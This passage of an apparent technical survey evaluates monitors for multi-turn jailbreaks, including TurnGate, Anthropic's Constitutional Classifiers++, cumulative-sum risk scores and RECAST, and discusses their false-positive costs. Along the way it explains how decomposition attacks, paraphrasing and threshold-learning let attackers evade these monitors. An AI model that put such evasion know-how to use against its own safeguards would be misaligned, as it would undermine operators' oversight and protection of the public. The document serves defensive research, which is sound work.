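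A 10% limit on the false-positive rate is far too loose for a public chatbot. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 1%. In a million conversations, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
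|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Scores that depend on the share of harmful conversations can hide this. F1, a common score, combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94 out of 1, but on the million conversations above, its F1 is about 0.02. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of F1.

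Low rates also take a lot of data to confirm. If a monitor flags none of n harmless conversations, a tester can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The 525 harmless decomposition transcripts that Pramod and colleagues used for evaluation could therefore show at best that a rate is below about 0.6%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations without a single flag.

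### What simulated conversations leave out

Testers usually have language models write these conversations, because recruiting thousands of people to attack a chatbot would be slow and expensive. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users ask more questions and are more polite than real ones, and that they are especially unreliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found them wordy and polite, although giving them a user profile helped. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) explains that developers train these models to be good assistants, so they write cooperative, well-organised messages even when they play the user. It proposes training separate models to imitate users.

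These three studies covered ordinary tasks, not attacks, so for safety tests they raise the most doubt about simulated harmless conversations. Real people are often abrupt and inconsistent, and a monitor might flag them more or less often than it flags tidy simulated users. If it flags speakers of one dialect more often, a test with simulated users could easily miss that.

A simulated attacker may fail because it refuses, as Claude did, or because it keeps repeating itself, as GPT-4o-mini did. A more skilled or patient attacker may still succeed.

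A fixed set of transcripts doesn't change in response to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues tried to compensate by having Gemma reword transcripts that a monitor had caught, though Gemma couldn't change what the agent had already done. In at most 5 of 40 cases, the reworded transcript escaped detection and kept the harm. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, in which the agent is the attacker and chooses its actions to avoid notice. There, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten tries.

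Gemma was also given the attacker's goal when it wrote its part of the decomposition transcripts, so its text could contain clues that real transcripts wouldn't. When Pramod and colleagues had it write 50 harmful transcripts again without the goal, one monitor's AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. They acknowledge that other clues may remain.

An operator can check a false-positive rate on real traffic by having people review a sample of the flags. Recall is much harder to check. In the example above, the monitor misses 10 harmful conversations in a million, so reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged conversations would most likely find none of them. Estimates of recall must therefore come mostly from constructed tests, even though these may not resemble real attacks.

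## Can a monitor that reads the whole conversation step in at the right turn?

Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested caught harmful conversations but flagged them too early. Shen and colleagues trained a monitor called TurnGate to block at the closure turn, the first turn whose reply would give the user enough to carry out the harmful goal. In their main test, TurnGate blocked 41.4% of harmful conversations at that turn and 40.9% earlier, and missed 17.7%.

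TurnGate checks each of the main model's replies before the user sees it. It reads the conversation so far, including the user's new message and the pending reply, and outputs a single token that means either pass or block. The user sees the reply if it passes and otherwise gets a refusal, which in the basic version ends the conversation. TurnGate has no information about the user's goal beyond this text. Because TurnGate needs the complete reply, the service can't show the answer word by word as the main model writes it.

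### Putting a value on timing

Shen and colleagues treat this as a stopping problem, in which a decision-maker watches events unfold and has to choose when to act. They write t* for the closure turn and η for the turn at which the monitor blocks. If a conversation never reaches closure, t* is infinite, and if the monitor never blocks, η is infinite. Each conversation then earns a reward or incurs a cost:

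| Conversation | Monitor's action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never reaches closure | Never blocks | + u_ben |
| Never reaches closure | Blocks at any turn | − c_fp |
| Reaches closure | Blocks at closure (η = t*) | + u_hit |
| Reaches closure | Blocks too early (η < t*) | − c_early × (1 − φ) |
| Reaches closure | Blocks too late or never (η > t*) | − c_miss |

The objective is the average value over all conversations. The first two rows include attackers who fail to get enough information, so blocking a failed attack counts as a false positive.

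The term φ gives partial credit, from 0 to 1, for early blocks. Shen and colleagues use three versions of it. The strictest gives no credit, the second gives η ÷ t* (the turn of the block divided by the turn of closure), and the third gives the square of that fraction. In an example from Shen, Wei and colleagues' project page *TurnGate* (2026), a conversation reaches closure at turn 4, and a block at turn 2 earns 0, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively.

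The relative size of the costs determines how sure the monitor should be before it blocks. Suppose a conversation has reached its last turn, and either this reply completes the harm or the conversation is harmless. If p is the probability that it completes the harm, blocking has the higher expected value when

p (u_hit + c_miss) > (1 − p)(u_ben + c_fp)

With all four values set to 1, the monitor should block if p is above 50%. If the harm from a miss is set to 97 instead, the threshold falls to 2%. An operator who fears a catastrophe would then block many conversations that are probably harmless, even if the monitor estimates p perfectly.

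*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) favours detectors that are accurate and raise an alert as early as possible in a harmful conversation. By that standard an alert at turn 1 is ideal, but Shen and colleagues would give it at most a quarter of the credit if closure came at turn 4. Their stricter scoring makes more sense if a user's first questions are useful to honest people and don't yet show where the conversation is going.

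The closure turn is an estimate. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can depend on what the attacker already knows and on which model judges whether the information is sufficient. A trained chemist may have enough information after two replies, while a beginner may need six.

### Sixteen thousand simulated conversations

To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID). They started with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts from the existing WildJailbreak collection, half about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. The harmless prompts share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so the conversations generated from them serve as hard negatives. They generated 20 conversations from each prompt, giving 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

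An automated attacker held the harmful conversations. It chose each question based on the previous answers, and if one line of questioning led nowhere, it went back and tried another. After each turn, a language model judged whether the conversation contained enough information to achieve the goal. The first turn at which it did was labeled the closure turn, and the conversation ended there. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rechecked these labels and confirmed that the information available before the closure turn was insufficient.

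This method leaves failed attacks out of the dataset, and every harmful conversation ends at closure. The monitor therefore cannot block late in the main test, so a miss always means it never blocked.

In one of the harmful examples, the goal is a phishing site that steals cryptocurrency. The user first asks how web applications protect transactions, then about one particular kind of protection, and finally how to imitate it on a phishing site. TurnGate blocks the third turn. A GPT-5.2 monitor that reads only the user's messages blocks the second, where the word "phishing" first appears. Two other monitors block nothing. The last request is openly harmful, and a good per-turn check should have caught it too, so this is a weak example of harm that shows only across several turns.

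Shen and colleagues kept 15% of the prompts for the final test, so no prompt appeared in both training and testing. The test set has 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts, with 20 conversations per prompt, which makes 1,200 conversations of each kind. Conversations that grow from the same prompt have a lot in common, so the results are less certain than the number of conversations suggests.

### Training in two stages

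TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. Shen and colleagues turned the values in the table into a reward for each turn. TurnGate gains u_ben for a pass before closure and loses c_miss for a pass at closure. For a block, it gains or loses the amount given in the table.

In the first stage, supervised training, the model learned to copy the correct decision at each turn. Turns with a larger reward or penalty counted more. Without this weighting, the many turns where passing is correct could outweigh the few where blocking is correct.

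The second stage used reinforcement learning, which makes decisions more likely if they lead to better results. It estimated how good each decision was with

Âₜ = R̂ₜ + γλ Âₜ₊₁

Here R̂ₜ is the reward for the turn, adjusted for comparison with other conversations from the same prompt. Âₜ₊₁ is the estimate for the next turn, and including it gives each decision some credit or blame for what follows. The factor γλ reduces the influence of later turns. The training also limited how far the model could move from its first-stage behaviour. The training used recorded conversations, so the attacker couldn't respond to TurnGate's blocks.

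### Results on recorded conversations

The table compares TurnGate with three untrained alternatives and with simpler ways of training the same small model:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful, blocked at closure | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen Guard | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
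| Qwen3-4B, one label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, one label per turn, all turns weighted equally | 93.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, after TurnGate's first stage | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard blocked about 0.2% of both kinds of conversation, so its decisions barely distinguished between them. It received the same input as TurnGate, the full history and the pending reply. Giving a classifier the whole conversation is therefore not enough if it has learned only to recognise text that is harmful by itself. Adding a summary written by another model hardly helped, as Llama Guard still missed 99.0%.

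Llama Guard does better on some other multi-turn attacks. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) used it to check the messages and replies in 50 attacks from each of three multi-turn test sets. Llama Guard blocked 2% of the attacks in a set that splits a goal into harmless-looking questions, much as MTID does. It blocked 54% in another set and 86% in a set of attacks that escalate, which are more likely to contain a message or reply that looks harmful by itself.

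The system Guida and colleagues built asks a general language model separate questions about the user's aim, any authority the user claims, and whether the conversation is escalating. If none of the answers leads to a block, the system checks the reply. It blocked 78% of the attacks in the set where Llama Guard blocked 2%, without any training on them. It also blocked 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are all single messages.

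The GPT-5.2 monitor in the table is the sequential monitor described earlier. TurnGate, which runs on a much smaller model, blocked less than half as many harmless conversations and missed less than half as many harmful ones. But it had trained on conversations from the same attacker and on the same two subjects, while GPT-5.2 had only a prompt. The comparison shows that specialised training can help a great deal when the attacks resemble the training data.

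The training labels made a large difference. When Shen and colleagues trained the small model with one label for the whole conversation, it missed only 8.9% of harmful conversations but blocked 39% of harmless ones. It hadn't learned which turn made a conversation dangerous, and 63% of its decisions on harmful conversations were early blocks. When they trained it with a label for each turn and equal weights, it let nearly everything through.

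Most of the safety gained in the second training stage came from blocking sooner, although Shen and colleagues credit more accurate decisions about closure. Misses fell by 20 percentage points in that stage, of which 13 became early blocks and only 7 became blocks at the closure turn. Together, the two kinds of block stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations in time.

The early blocks came well before closure. Judging by the partial-credit scores, they came a little under halfway there on average, and judging by the reported average distance from closure, they were about two turns early. The conversations were therefore probably around four turns long, which is short compared with the 51-reply tests described in the previous section.

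Most of Pramod and colleagues' monitors running on Gemma 4 placed their first flag inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of harmful decompositions, even with thresholds picked in hindsight. Also counting flags raised up to four messages before the window increased that share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they examined, but didn't change which monitors did best.

### When the attacker can respond

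Shen and colleagues also ran the automated attacker against the live system. After a refusal or an unhelpful answer, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue in another direction. It had five attempts per round.

The attacker achieved 26% of its goals with one round and just under 68% with five rounds, or 25 attempts. If each goal had an independent 26% chance of being achieved in each round, five rounds would have achieved about 78%, so some goals seem to have been harder to reach than others.

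The attacker succeeded least often against TurnGate at every budget, but TurnGate's advantage was modest at the largest one, although Shen and colleagues describe it as substantially more robust than the alternatives. At that budget, the attacker achieved about 77% of its goals against Intention Analysis, in which a language model first describes the user's intention and then judges the description. If the test used all 60 held-out harmful prompts, the difference between the two defenses is five or six prompts, which could easily be due to chance. TurnGate more clearly helps by making an attacker try more times, and an operator can record each blocked attempt.

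### One in six hard negatives

TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations in the main test, or about 200 of 1,200. It would block a much smaller share of everyday conversations, because few of them resemble an attack. The burden would fall on people who work in these fields. Someone who has ten harmless conversations like those in the test has an 84% chance of having at least one blocked, if the errors are independent.

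Some of the 200 may be labeling errors. Shen and colleagues give an example that starts from a request to define the term "drug trafficking". The simulated user asks about the sociology of trafficking, then about cross-border family networks, and finally about when and where border enforcement has blind spots. Because the original prompt was harmless, the whole conversation counts as harmless. TurnGate passed it, while one of the GPT-5.2 monitors blocked the last turn, which counted as an error. A cautious human reviewer might have blocked it too.

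Shen and colleagues compare the monitors without matching their false-positive rates. TurnGate's rate is 16.6%, higher than the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allowed, and even 10% is far too high for a public chatbot. To reduce false positives, an operator could try blocking only when the probability of the "block" token exceeds a stricter threshold, but would then miss more harmful conversations, and the results don't show how many more.

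### Moving to another subject

Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on only one subject and tested it on both. "Blocked" in the third column refers to harmless conversations, and the other columns refer to harmful ones:

| Trained on | Tested on | Harmless, blocked | At closure | Early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 39.9% | 39.3% | 20.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 13.7% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 50.3% |
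| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 42.0% | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26.1% | 32.8% | 26.0% | 41.2% |

The TurnGate paper calls the drop in performance on a new subject moderate, which describes the combined score better than the individual error rates. On cybersecurity, a monitor trained only on chemistry missed more than twice as many harmful conversations as one trained on cybersecurity. On chemistry, a monitor trained only on cybersecurity missed more than three times as many harmful conversations as one trained on chemistry, and blocked ten times as many harmless ones. TurnGate still caught about 50% of the cybersecurity attacks and 59% of the chemistry attacks when trained only on the other subject, so it did learn something general. But an operator who adds a new risk category would need new training data for it.

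The monitors trained and tested on a single subject blocked only 2.6% and 7.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 16.6% for the one trained on both. This may suggest that separate monitors work better, but the tests aren't fully comparable. Intention Analysis with GPT-5.2 blocked about 15% of harmless conversations on average in the single-subject tests and 25% in the main test. Because it involved no training, those figures should have been about equal if the tests had used the same conversations and settings.

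TurnGate lowered the live attacker's success in 10 of 12 categories across three other collections of harmful prompts. Success fell by up to 45% for illegal goods in one collection and by up to 40% for physical harm in another. TurnGate made no difference for economic harm or for malware and hacking in one collection. The malware and hacking result is surprising, since half of the training data was about cybersecurity. TurnGate also lowered attack success when the main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.2, and when a different automated attacker held the conversations, though by less in the second case.

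### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic, by contrast, has published a system designed mainly to protect a large commercial service at low cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed.

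An earlier version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers could get past it by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model disguise its answer, because each classifier checked only one side of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the output together with its input. TurnGate also takes the reply into account, but the exchange classifier checks it in small batches while the model is still writing, so it can stop a reply partway through.

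Running a second language model on every exchange is expensive, so the final system starts with a *linear probe*. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score, known as a logit. If the score is above a threshold, the service sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

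z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A probe adds little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model, the size of TurnGate. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

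Training the probe raises a timing problem much like TurnGate's. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

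wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ ÷ τ)

where z̄ₜ is the average score over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all scored tokens s, and τ controls how unevenly the weights fall. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. The averaging keeps one odd token from triggering a flag. In this way the probe learns to flag the harmful part of an exchange without anyone marking where it starts, whereas TurnGate needed a closure label for every harmful conversation.

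### How Anthropic tested them

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key facts, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A strategy that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

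| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system over about 1,736 hours of work and 198,000 attempts, and it took 30 hours to find. No one in the programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. One vulnerability is too few to establish that this system is more robust than the others. If it had the same rate of vulnerabilities per attempt as the third system, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about 48% of the time. At the first system's rate, this would happen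 about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the models attacked and in some of the questions and rewards.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that no universal jailbreak had yet been discovered. Experts outside the paid programme had already found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported that the automated search described earlier had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

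The reduction in compute is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4, while *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported 23.7% for the original version. To measure refusals, Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

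Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 of them. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% in the table, and the two systems in between had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the system was right to refuse, because nobody can label a month of traffic perfectly.

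This rate isn't directly comparable with TurnGate's 16.6%, because Cunningham and colleagues measured ordinary traffic, nearly all of which has nothing to do with weapons, while Shen and colleagues used only harmless conversations designed to look suspicious. If 1% of ordinary conversations resembled the ones Shen and colleagues used, TurnGate would block about 0.17% of all traffic, counting only those conversations.

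### Long conversations remain untested

The exchange classifier can judge a reply in its full conversational context, but Cunningham and colleagues report no results by number of turns. They don't measure whether the system acts before, at or after the turn that completes the harm. When comparing probes and classifiers, they cut off the recorded attacks at 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 words, and a long conversation with detailed answers can exceed that. Their tests also lack harmless conversations like MTID's, which would show how often the system refuses a chemist who asks many related questions.

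In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that existing probe designs had trouble when they moved from short texts to long ones. They developed new designs that handle length better and tested them on cybersecurity misuse, including conversations with several turns. They found that a better design had to be combined with more varied training data to work well across different kinds of input. Google has since used probes based on this work in Gemini.

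Anthropic's probe may not have the same weakness, but a failure in the probe would matter more than one in the classifier, because the classifier reads only what the probe sends it. If the probe sent on 60% of slowly assembled attacks and the classifier caught 90% of those, the system would catch 54%. Even a perfect classifier would raise that only to 60%.

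## Can a running risk score catch slow escalation?

TurnGate rereads the conversation at every turn, so each check takes more work as the conversation grows. A monitor can avoid this by scoring only the newest turn, updating a running total and discarding the text. The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method for this in 1954 to help factories quickly notice when a process had begun to produce worse goods, even if no single sample looked bad enough to stop production.

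### Page's cumulative sum

The method keeps a sum S that starts at 0 and changes with each turn:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the score of the newest turn and k is an allowance subtracted every time. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a second number, h. Take the user from the earlier example, whose turns each score 0.2 and pass a gate set at 0.7. With k = 0.15 and h = 0.3, every turn adds 0.05:

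| Score of each turn | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 (alarm) |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second user never causes an alarm, even after a thousand turns.

The max keeps the sum from falling below zero. Without it, 20 turns of small talk scored at 0.02 each would bring the sum down to −2.6, and the first user could then send 57 turns scored at 0.2 each before the 58th triggered an alarm.

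Page's sum limits the total score that even a fully informed user can reach without setting off an alarm. After n turns, that total must be less than h + nk. Over 60 turns the limit is 9.3, while a per-turn gate at 0.7 would allow a total of almost 42. But this restricts harm only if the scores reflect how much the replies give away.

Adopting the sum replaces one learnable threshold with two, k and h. They are harder to learn than a per-turn threshold because each trial takes a whole conversation and users can't work out either number from a single alarm. An alarm at turn six, for example, would also fit k = 0.1 and h = 0.6. But a patient user mainly needs to know k.

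The sum also rises equally for a virologist whose ordinary questions score 0.2 and an attacker whose questions score the same, so both cause an alarm at turn six. Raising k to 0.2 would spare the virologist but let the attacker continue indefinitely. If harmless turns occasionally score well above k, a long enough harmless conversation will contain enough of them close together to cause an alarm.

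### Wald's sequential test

In the ideal case, the monitor would know how often each kind of turn comes from harmful and from harmless conversations. Abraham Wald developed a test for this situation during the Second World War. For each observation, it adds

log(probability if harmful ÷ probability if harmless)

The test declares the conversation harmful if the total reaches log((1 − β) ÷ α), and harmless if the total falls to log(β ÷ (1 − α)). Here α is the accepted share of false alarms and β the accepted share of misses. For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the limits are about 4.5 and −2.3. If every turn is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user, each turn adds 0.69 to the total, which passes the upper limit at turn seven. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

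Wald's test stops once it classifies a conversation as harmless, but the conversation can turn harmful later. Page's sum in effect restarts the test whenever the evidence falls to zero. A 1986 proof shows that Page's sum detects a change with the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms.

Both proofs assume that the observations are independent and that their probabilities are known and fixed. A factory machine doesn't change its output to pass inspection, but a user can choose each message after seeing the last reply and the gate's decision. The turns are no longer independent, and the probabilities for harmful turns depend on what the user has learned. If an attacker sends only messages that honest users send equally often, each turn adds log 1, or zero, to the score.

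### What the total is made of

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Page's sum to scores that a small network computes from a language model's internal activity. It converts each score r to log(r ÷ (1 − r)) and uses the average for harmless conversations as k. The textbook choice of k is between the harmless and harmful averages. With k at the harmless average, random variation tends to push the sum up because the sum cannot fall below zero, so long harmless conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm.

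When the sum is high but hasn't reached the alarm level, SafeDream simulates eight harmful and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long. It raises an early alarm if the harmful ones would push the sum much higher than the harmless ones. On three test sets, its alarms came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave a harmful reply, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. On average, five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised their alarms after the harmful reply. Yan and colleagues credit the early warning mainly to the simulations, and the low rate of false alarms to the cumulative sum.

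A much simpler scorer uses no language model at all. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, matches messages against lists of suspicious phrases. He first shows why averaging the turns wouldn't work: if every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after any number of turns. His own formula is

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + bonuses

with bonuses for several kinds of suspicious phrase, rising scores and repeated messages. It blocks at 0.7. On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, it had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences of the kinds his phrase lists cover, which probably raised the recall. On two other collections, in which the attackers used innocuous language, it caught nothing.

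Despite its name, this score stops accumulating once every turn matches. If every turn scored 0.2, the total without a bonus would be 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, so the formula would never block the conversation, however long it ran.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combine three signals in a framework they call Conversational Risk Accumulation. The first measures how far the conversation has drifted from its opening purpose. The second tracks what the replies have disclosed about each person, organisation or place, and gives more weight to sensitive details. The third measures whether the model has been refusing less often over the last six turns. The simplest version scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

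risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × fall in refusals

With drift at 0.3, disclosure at 0.6 and the fall in refusals at 0.7, the risk is 0.515, above the suggested warning level of 0.45. A second version, CRA-Net, passes the signals and a few other measurements to a small recurrent network, which learns how to combine them and carries a list of numbers forward from turn to turn.

Mishra and colleagues tested both on 2,000 artificial conversations, each with eight user turns. Half are harmful, and each of the five attack families has harmless counterparts on similar topics. The table gives the AUC for each family. The last column gives the AUC when the researchers left that family out of the training data.

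| Attack family | Weighted sum | CRA-Net | CRA-Net, family left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation, their term for decomposition | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Conditioning: gradual pressure to comply | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aggregation: many small details about one target | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Persona: a request made within a fictional role | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Stuffing: a request among long harmless turns | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

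An AUC below 0.5 means the monitor usually ranks harmless conversations as riskier than harmful ones. The weighted sum did this on aggregation because the harmless conversations produced a higher disclosure signal. They discuss historical figures such as Marie Curie and contain more names than the harmful conversations, which are about fictional people. The weighted sum also failed on the persona and stuffing families, which the researchers designed to keep the drift signal low.

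CRA-Net handled all five families of attack when it had trained on them, but it did worse than chance on fragmentation attacks when they were left out of its training data. Mishra and colleagues therefore say that CRA-Net isn't a general guardrail against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, read the full transcripts and reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on every family without any training on these conversations. Llama Guard had missed 99.8% of the decomposed conversations in the TurnGate tests. AUC isn't directly comparable to a miss rate at a fixed threshold, but the gap suggests that the harmful conversations here contain much more openly harmful text than those in the TurnGate tests.

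The framework also saves less computation than a running score should. The published implementation recalculates its signals over the whole conversation at every turn, which took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation. By comparison, Llama Guard read a complete eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

### False alarms on ordinary chats

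Mishra and colleagues also ran their monitors on 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared. With a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, CRA-Net flagged 80% of these ordinary chats. CRA-Net DA, a variant trained to rely less on features specific to one attack family, flagged all 1,000.

The researchers then chose new thresholds using the ShareGPT chats. At a threshold that kept false alarms to 1% or less, CRA-Net missed 36% of harmful conversations. For CRA-Net DA, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut false alarms from 100% to zero. The paper reports that CRA-Net DA caught every harmful test conversation at the higher threshold but only 90% at the lower one. Raising the threshold can't make a model catch more of the same conversations, so the two figures can't describe the same model on the same test.

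The paper recommends this setting for real use, but the researchers picked the threshold and counted the false alarms on the same chats. Because a change of 0.016 separated flagging everyone from flagging no one, slightly different traffic could bring the false alarms back. For an earlier version of CRA-Net DA, the paper reports a false-alarm rate of zero in the text but 60% in a table.

### Losses when the attack changes

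The paper describes three adaptive tests, which alter harmful conversations to make them harder to detect. It says the tests measure changes in the risk score and warning time, but reports no results for either. The alterations are fixed in advance, so the tests don't simulate someone who adjusts to the monitor's decisions.

The nearest measured loss comes from rewording. The first version of the benchmark built its conversations from a small stock of sentences, and for the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of each. The researchers repeated the training and testing with three attack families:

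| Result for CRA-Net | Original wording | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all three families | 0.993 | 0.829 |
| AUC, fragmentation | 0.959 | 0.417 |
| Harmless counterparts flagged, with a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks | 0.8% | 42.5% |

CRA-Net's training data included paraphrases and its performance still fell this much, so its first results probably depended a good deal on recognising stock sentences. CRA-Net DA had an AUC of 0.919 on both versions. With the original wording, CRA-Net first crossed its threshold with an average of 1.8 turns left, and CRA-Net DA with 3.7 left. The paper gives no warning times for the paraphrased version, so the loss of warning time is unknown.

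A threshold chosen on one set of conversations can work poorly on another. CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.919 on 750 three-turn attacks, which the paper describes as human-written, and 222 ordinary three-turn chats. But at the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, it caught only 21% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the chats. The AUC may also be too high, because the attacks and the chats come from different collections and may differ in style.

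### Forecasting the harmful turn

A monitor can also predict when harm will occur, instead of adding up the risk so far. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, a system that does this from the text alone. RECAST converts each message and its reply into a list of numbers, compares the newest turn with recent and older ones, and estimates the probability that the first harmful reply will come in one, two or three turns. It adds these probabilities to get a risk score and warns when the score exceeds 0.5.

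After the fifth turn of a test conversation about car theft, RECAST estimated an 85% risk of a harmful reply, with most of that risk two or three turns ahead. The harmful reply came two turns later. When the researchers removed the third turn from the history, the estimate fell to 0.4%. RECAST's estimate therefore depended on the combination of the third and fifth turns, which a sum of separate scores can't represent.

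Lin and colleagues trained RECAST on 5,000 harmful conversations and 5,000 harmless ones, with the harmless ones rewritten from harmful ones to keep the topic and vocabulary. On recorded conversations it warned before 88.3% of harmful outcomes, by an average of 2.41 turns, and gave false alarms on 12.3% of harmless conversations. The results varied by subject and length:

| Conversations | Harmful, warned in time | Harmless, flagged |
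|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm | 77.1% | 4.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.3% | 15.1% |
| Privacy violations | 94.3% | 24.6% |
| Up to 3 turns, all subjects | 79.4% | 5.3% |
| 8 turns or more, all subjects | 93.2% | 19.3% |

False alarms were more than three times as common in long conversations as in short ones. Raising the warning threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the overall false alarm rate from 18.6% to 9.8%, but reduced the share of timely warnings from 91.8% to 85.7% and the average lead from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

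RECAST did much worse in live tests, where a warning ended the conversation. Four automated attack methods succeeded against three models 71.5% of the time without a defense and 45.9% with RECAST. If RECAST had warned in time of 88.3% of the otherwise successful attacks, the success rate would have fallen to about 8%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, though the live tests used different harmful goals and two attack methods that RECAST hadn't been trained on.

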